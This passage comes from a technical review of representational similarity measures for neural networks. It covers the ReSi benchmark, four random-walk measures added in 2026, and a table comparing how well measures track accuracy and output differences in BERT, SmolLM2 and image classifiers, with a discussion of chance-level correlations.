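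How the data is prepared can matter as much as which measure is used. Orthogonal Procrustes and the Procrustes size-and-shape distance both rotate one representation to fit the other, and differ only in whether they first rescale each table of activations to the same overall size. For GraphSAGE, the correlation with output differences was 0.63 with rescaling and −0.18 without. The overlap score rescales every map and the ranking score ignores the length of every activation, so it would be worth checking how these choices affect both scores.

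ReSi uses only the last hidden layer, except in its test of layer order, whereas the 2023 comparisons also cover middle layers. Klabunde and colleagues confirmed that their networks behaved as intended, but two networks can behave identically and still work differently inside.

### New measures on ReSi in 2026

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, added four measures to the 24. All four turn the table of similarities between images that CKA uses into the probabilities of a random walk from image to image. In two of them, the walk takes several steps within one layer. The other two combine several layers, so a walk from one image to another is likely only if some third image is near the first in one layer and near the second in the next.

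The table compares the best of the 24 earlier measures with the best of the four new ones. BERT and SmolLM2 are language models, used here to classify film reviews, and the other four models are image classifiers.

| Network | Difference in | Best earlier measure | Best new measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Accuracy | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| SmolLM2 | Accuracy | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| BERT | Output | 0.56 | 0.41 |
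| SmolLM2 | Output | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| ResNet18 | Accuracy | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| ResNet101 | Accuracy | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| VGG11 | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| VGG19 | Accuracy | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The result for SmolLM2's outputs is a clear improvement. For text, layers spread across the whole network worked best in the accuracy test, while the deepest layers worked best in the output test. If the researchers chose the layers by looking at these same results, the scores make the measure look somewhat better than it is.

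The values for image classifiers are low enough that chance could explain most of them. With 45 unrelated pairs of numbers, a correlation typically deviates from 0 by about 0.15, and the best of 24 unrelated measures would reach about 0.29 on average. Many of the measures are related, which lowers this figure, but one unusual network affects nine of the 45 pairs, which raises it. For ResNet101 and VGG19, there is little evidence that any of the 28 measures tracks differences in accuracy. The differences between copies of one network may be too small for the measures to track.

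None of these tests has included the overlap score or the ranking score. The caption experiment tested CAVs, which the ranking score uses, but not the correlation of image scores between networks. The ranking score would fit into ReSi's image tests with little change because it gives one number for two layers. An analyst would need only concept examples and the pooled activations. The shortcut test would suit it especially well because the artificial clue could serve as one of the concepts. The overlap score needs the full grid of activations. It also produces a table, so the analyst would first have to choose a rule for turning it into one number, such as the average over the best pairing.
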